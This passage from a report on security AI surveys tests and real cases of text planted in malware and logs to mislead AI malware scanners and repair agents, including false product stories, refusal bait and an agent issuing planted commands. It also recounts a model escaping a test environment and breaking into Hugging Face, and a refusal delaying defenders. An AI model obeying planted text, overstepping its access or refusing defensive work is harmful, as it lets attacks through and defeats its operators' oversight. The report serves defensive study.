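Choi and colleagues tested three more capable models on malicious Windows programs. They added text presenting each program as part of a genuine security product, which would have innocent reasons to watch the keyboard or capture the screen. They put the text in a part of the file that never runs and left the programs' code alone, but did not run the altered files to confirm they still worked.

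Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of 50 unaltered programs malicious. With the added text, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Plain commands changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. A story that only claimed a harmless academic purpose succeeded in 40% of cases, so much of the effect came from explaining the suspicious functions. The security-product story fitted a set of Linux malware less well and succeeded with 16 of those 40 programs.

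OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of the 35 altered Windows programs benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a verdict milder than "malicious", usually "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 43%. A milder verdict can move a file down an analyst's queue. These figures may overstate the effect of the planted text, because the researchers selected the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other two models may have rated some of them only suspicious before the text was added.

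Canale's tests on alerts gave a similar result for Gemini 4. Plain commands changed none of its verdicts. A second language model then played an attacker who wrote plausible stories, saw each verdict and tried again. Of the 28 attacks it could target, Gemini 4 closed four without any planted text and about four more after the first story. Later stories gained nothing, though the attacker had only four attempts. A smaller Google model was much more susceptible to repeated attempts, closing 22% of the cases it had not already closed after one story and 56% within eight.

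Plain commands, which most clearly try to replace the model's task with another, have become the least effective kind of planted text. The false explanations that still work resemble what a dishonest employee might tell a human investigator. Better models may keep getting harder to fool this way, but some legitimate software does monitor the keyboard for good reasons, so a model that rejected every such explanation would raise many false alarms.

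### Models that can run commands

Planted text can make a model miss an attack, and if the model has permission to repair systems, it can also make the model do damage itself. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that investigated faults in cloud services and could run commands to fix them. Shah planted 32 instructions, many disguised as routine repair advice, in logs and error reports, and tried each one five times per model. The test software intercepted the models' commands before they could do harm.

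Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86% of trials. It also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so part of its problem was that it tended to act on whatever it read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the planted command in none of its trials. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised planted text in 80% of trials but still issued the planted command in 9%.

Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything brought every rate below 2% except Llama's, which was still 30%. Shah also tested commercial prompt-injection filters. They caught at most one of the 32 instructions, although they detected the same text without the surrounding log entries.

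### Text found in real malware

Attackers have begun to plant text meant for language models in real malware. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET in September 2026, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs a program that downloads more malware. The attackers included a comment requesting help with building a nuclear weapon. They seem to have expected a language model to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

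Unlike in the earlier examples, the attacker doesn't need the model to call the script harmless. The attack works if the analysis ends without a verdict and the surrounding system then lets the file through. WeLiveSecurity and *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) both call the comment an attempt. An earlier campaign, Hades, used similar text in June. Ferreira's (2026) headline, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, presents the trick as a success, but WeLiveSecurity lists it among attempts to interfere with scanners. WeLiveSecurity also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can consider at once.

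Cisco's research group Talos reviewed 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice of planting text for language models to a script that gave attackers remote control of a computer. The script opened with a comment meant to assure AI tools that the script was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four groups or people. Copying a comment takes little effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

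Talos also tested the techniques, and the best ones steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is far from reliable, but still useful to an attacker, since adding the text takes little effort. Choi and colleagues cite another case, a 2025 malware sample containing a planted command that a model recognised and refused to follow. These accounts show that attackers expect to encounter language models, but not that planted text has caused a product in use to let an attack through.

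There is better evidence that a refusal can hinder defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to a less restricted one delayed the company's response. The refusal had much the same effect that UAC-0099 was apparently hoping for, although nobody had planted text to cause it.

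### Defences and what they leave open

The simplest defense against refusal bait is to treat a refusal as a reason for closer inspection. A script that makes a model refuse is unusual, so the bait then draws attention to the script. But Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, notes that waiting for a person to review the file gives the attacker time. Attackers could also flood analysts with refusals. If a service receives 10,000 files a day and the model refuses 0.5% of them, analysts have 50 extra files to examine. An attacker who submits 500 harmless files containing bait raises that to 550. A second model with fewer restrictions could review some of these files, though it may be easier to mislead in other ways.

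Defenders can also search for the planted text. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Talos tool that looks for text addressed to AI analysts, among other signs of AI in malware. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be plain text. This is true of a comment that attackers copy word for word, but a story written like ordinary product documentation is much harder to tell from real documentation, even though it is just as visible.

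Warning the model helps somewhat. When Choi and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat all text in a file as written by the attacker and to verify any claims in it, the share of malicious programs it classified as benign fell from 83% to 43%.

Fixed formats help more when they limit a model's actions than when they limit its verdicts. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lets a model choose only from a closed list of responses, and separate software checks the details. A planted instruction therefore cannot make the model issue a destructive command outside the list, but it might still make the model apply a permitted response to the wrong target, such as blocking a genuine customer's address. The same study reports that a filter raised detection of prompt injection from 25.0% to 94.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.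 Shah's filters did far worse, but on different text, so a buyer would need to test a filter on the logs it will process.

Checks that do not involve language are harder to fool with planted text. If a file is labelled as coming from a well-known company, ordinary software can verify its digital signature and pass the result to the model. Choi and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. A missing signature is little evidence of malware, since a lot of legitimate software is unsigned. Malware also sometimes has a valid signature, as did the fake recipe application that Unit 42 found.

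Canale went further by limiting which alerts the model could close. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Of 127 attacks that the detectors found, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25, and false alarms still fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The simulated attacker targeted seven of those 25 and hid none. Twice it got the model to close an alert, but each time the attack had also set off another alert that the planted text did not reach.

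In three new simulations, though, the model hid four of 23 attacks even though no attacker was trying to influence it. The rule also depends on the earlier detectors, which an intruder can evade with the older methods. If those detectors give an attack a low enough score, the model decides whether to hide it, and if the score is lower still, the detectors raise no alert.

Finally, the system can keep the original records and show them beside the model's conclusion. Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite the fields that support any benign judgment. An analyst who opens the record would then see that the reassuring explanation came from the visitor's own username. This works only for cases that somebody opens, and the model is meant to reduce their number. A team could also check a random sample of the alerts the model closes, but if five of 1,000 closed alerts are real attacks,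 a sample of 50 has only about a 23% chance of including even one.
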